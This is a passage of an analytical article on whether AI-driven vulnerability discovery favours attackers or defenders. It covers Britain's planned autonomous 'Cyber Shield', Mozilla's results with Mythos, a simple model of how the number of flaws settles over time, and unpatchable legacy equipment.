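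Much of this doesn't exist yet. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that automated scanning is already available in some form but fully automatic repair is not, and that the July outline has no timeline. In May, Anne Keast-Butler, who runs the NCSC's parent agency GCHQ, spoke of having the system working within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would double almost 13 times in those five years.

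The plan is also in tension with the joint guidance, which the NCSC helped write and which advises using agents only for low-risk tasks. Two months later, the NCSC proposed letting agents repair the systems that run power and water. The two positions are compatible if agents take on that role gradually, as they prove reliable. The NCSC does plan to test the system before expanding it, but attackers aren't waiting for those tests to finish.

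A national network of defending agents would have the same weaknesses as any other agent network, including shared blind spots if the agents run on the same model. If the agents acted automatically on each other's warnings, a false warning could block a harmless website across the country. The NCSC recognises that it must secure how the agents cooperate, and says some of the functions need significant further research.

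Several security professionals told Computer Weekly they were more worried about basic problems. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked whether anyone would act on the agents' findings, or whether they would "disappear into the abyss". Michael Jepson of CybaVerse said organisations are often breached through weak passwords and bad settings, which an AI agent wouldn't flag. Jepson's objection seems weaker than Marriott's, because attackers' agents found those problems with ARTEX. A red agent could look for them too, ideally before attackers do.

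### The case for defenders

The National Academies expect attackers to benefit first and defenders to benefit more later, provided the defenders invest. Their main argument is that defenders can see their own systems. A company could keep an up-to-date record of every machine, program and account it owns, and have AI continuously search it for weaknesses, repair them and watch for intruders. An attacker has to discover the same things from outside and would find it hard to catch up.

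The National Academies also consider ways to give defenders more time, such as restricting access to the most capable models and controlling exports of the chips they need. They expect these measures to be imperfect, because other countries and open-weight developers will produce similar models. Organisations therefore have to make the investment quickly, and they don't always do so. The NCSC complains that "tech on the cheap" has left longstanding weaknesses for AI to find.

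Some early evidence suggests that owners do benefit more. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026), a review of public vulnerability records, found that disclosures had more than doubled, while those from outsiders, such as independent researchers and bounty programmes, had risen only 1.6-fold. Outsiders' disclosures had previously been growing faster than those of software makers. Makers always had access to their own code, so the reversal suggests that AI has helped them make better use of it. Few records identify the tool used to find a flaw, so the review couldn't determine how much of the change was due to AI. It also found more discoveries by people with no established track record, which suggests that the skill is spreading to less experienced attackers too.

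Adkins and colleagues described in October 2025 how this might develop, and called their account speculation. AI would first help researchers find flaws, and companies would then turn the search into a routine service. Software makers would build the search into development, removing most flaws before release. Finally, organisations would have "self-healing" networks that found and repaired flaws in running software. A year later, Mozilla and the UK departments have reached roughly the middle of this sequence, but self-healing networks remain a plan.

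Aybars Tuncdogan makes a more cautious version of the argument in RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, comparing AI with the hacking tools that became widely available in the 2000s. Both attackers and defenders adopted those tools, and the contest moved to what the tools couldn't do. On this view, the danger is mostly in the transition, and neither side wins permanently. The comparison has limits, because those tools needed a person to run them, and an attacker could not start thousands of them with a single request. Tuncdogan also warns that defenders could become dependent on a few AI companies, which might raise prices, change their rules or suffer breaches.

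The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, by Dave Chismon, gives a reason to doubt that better tools will be enough. Chismon quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. AI can supply the working exploit an attacker needs, but a defender may need permission to restart a payroll system on a Friday, and AI can't do much if the finance director refuses.

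### Do flaws run out?

If a program contains a limited number of flaws, each one that defenders fix leaves fewer for attackers. TechRadar's *Mozilla says Anthropic’s Mythos is ‘every bit as capable’* reports Mozilla's view that the "zero-days are numbered". *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), a summary of Mozilla's argument, says that Mythos could find every kind of flaw that people can, and that it found none that an expert couldn't have found. Mozilla's optimism depends on people still being able to understand the software. If AI starts writing programs too complicated for anyone to follow, flaws could multiply faster than other AI systems find them.

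*Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) takes the opposite position and offers a formal proof that code contains infinitely many vulnerabilities. Even so, they could become harder to find, just as prime numbers never run out but become rarer as numbers get larger. Attackers care about how much work it takes to find the next usable flaw.

Older studies disagree about whether finding and fixing flaws leaves noticeably fewer of them. *Vulnerability Abundance* describes one by Ozment and Schechter, who followed the operating system OpenBSD through 15 releases over seven and a half years. People reported fewer flaws in the original code over time, but the median flaw had survived for at least 2.6 years. Eric Rescorla studied two widely used web servers and found that people reported flaws at a roughly constant rate, which suggested that fixing them hardly reduced the number left.

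New code complicates the question, because it brings new flaws. A simple model shows how the two effects combine. If programmers add *n* flaws a month, and defenders find and fix a fraction *f* of all the remaining flaws each month, the number eventually settles at:

*n / f*

| New flaws per month | Share fixed per month | Number the program settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 500 |
| 10 | 20% | 50 |
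| 30 | 20% | 150 |
| 30 | 2% | 1,500 |

In this example, if AI tripled the rate at which programmers add flaws but also made repair ten times faster, the program would still end up much safer. If AI only sped up the writing of code, the program would end up with three times as many flaws. Searching for flaws is therefore still worthwhile when programmers keep adding code, but the flaws never reach zero, so a company has to keep searching for as long as it keeps programming.

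The model also shows why the surge in reported flaws doesn't settle the dispute. If a program has 500 flaws and its repair rate jumps from 2% to 20% a month, it would produce 100 fixes a month instead of ten. Over a year or two the number would fall back towards ten, even though the program had become far safer. A program with an inexhaustible supply of flaws would look the same at first, but the number of reports wouldn't fall.

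To find out which is happening, someone would have to search old code, fix every flaw found, and repeat the search months later with the same model and budget. The Firefox results don't show which, because the second search used a much stronger model, so finding 271 flaws after the first search found 22 mostly shows how many the first one missed. The review of public records found that reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were several times more common in 2026. This suggests that AI is reaching old flaws that earlier searches missed, but it doesn't show how many are left.

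Fixing a flaw helps only if attackers would otherwise have found it. RUSI cites earlier RAND research finding that exploits for privately discovered flaws stayed useful for 6.9 years on average, which suggests that others rarely found the same flaws. AI may have changed this. If models that anyone can run rediscover most of the flaws that stronger models found, as in *HoF-Bench*, attackers and defenders will often find the same ones. Each repair is then more likely to remove a flaw that attackers could have used, but leaving a known flaw unrepaired becomes much more dangerous.

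### Systems nobody can fix

All of this depends on someone being able to repair the software. Some equipment no longer gets updates because its maker has gone out of business or stopped supporting it, and some runs factories that can't easily shut down for repairs. In CPO Magazine's *“Cyber Shield,” Britain’s Agentic AI Cyber Defense Project*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs cites a finding by the UK's National Audit Office that nearly a third of government IT is outdated "legacy" equipment. About half of the vulnerable systems had no fully funded plan to fix them.

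Other systems go unpatched because nobody takes responsibility for them. Krell describes a study which found that this often happens to devices that connect office networks to industrial equipment, because neither the office team nor the industrial team thinks it owns them. An agent can't repair a machine that the organisation doesn't know it has. The agent might help find such machines, but somebody would then have to decide who pays for them.

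Old equipment could account for a larger share of break-ins as other systems become more secure. Suppose old equipment that can't be patched accounts for half of an organisation's break-ins. If AI prevented nine-tenths of the break-ins to the other systems, total break-ins would fall by only 45%, and the old equipment would account for about 91% of those that remained. Attackers would probably also target the old equipment more once the other systems became harder to enter, so the total could fall by less.

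Replacing old equipment takes years. If the organisation replaced a tenth of its remaining old equipment each year, and nothing else became outdated, the unpatchable share would still be about 16% after seven years. Until those systems were replaced, the organisation would have to isolate them from the internet and from each other, which would make some jobs take longer.
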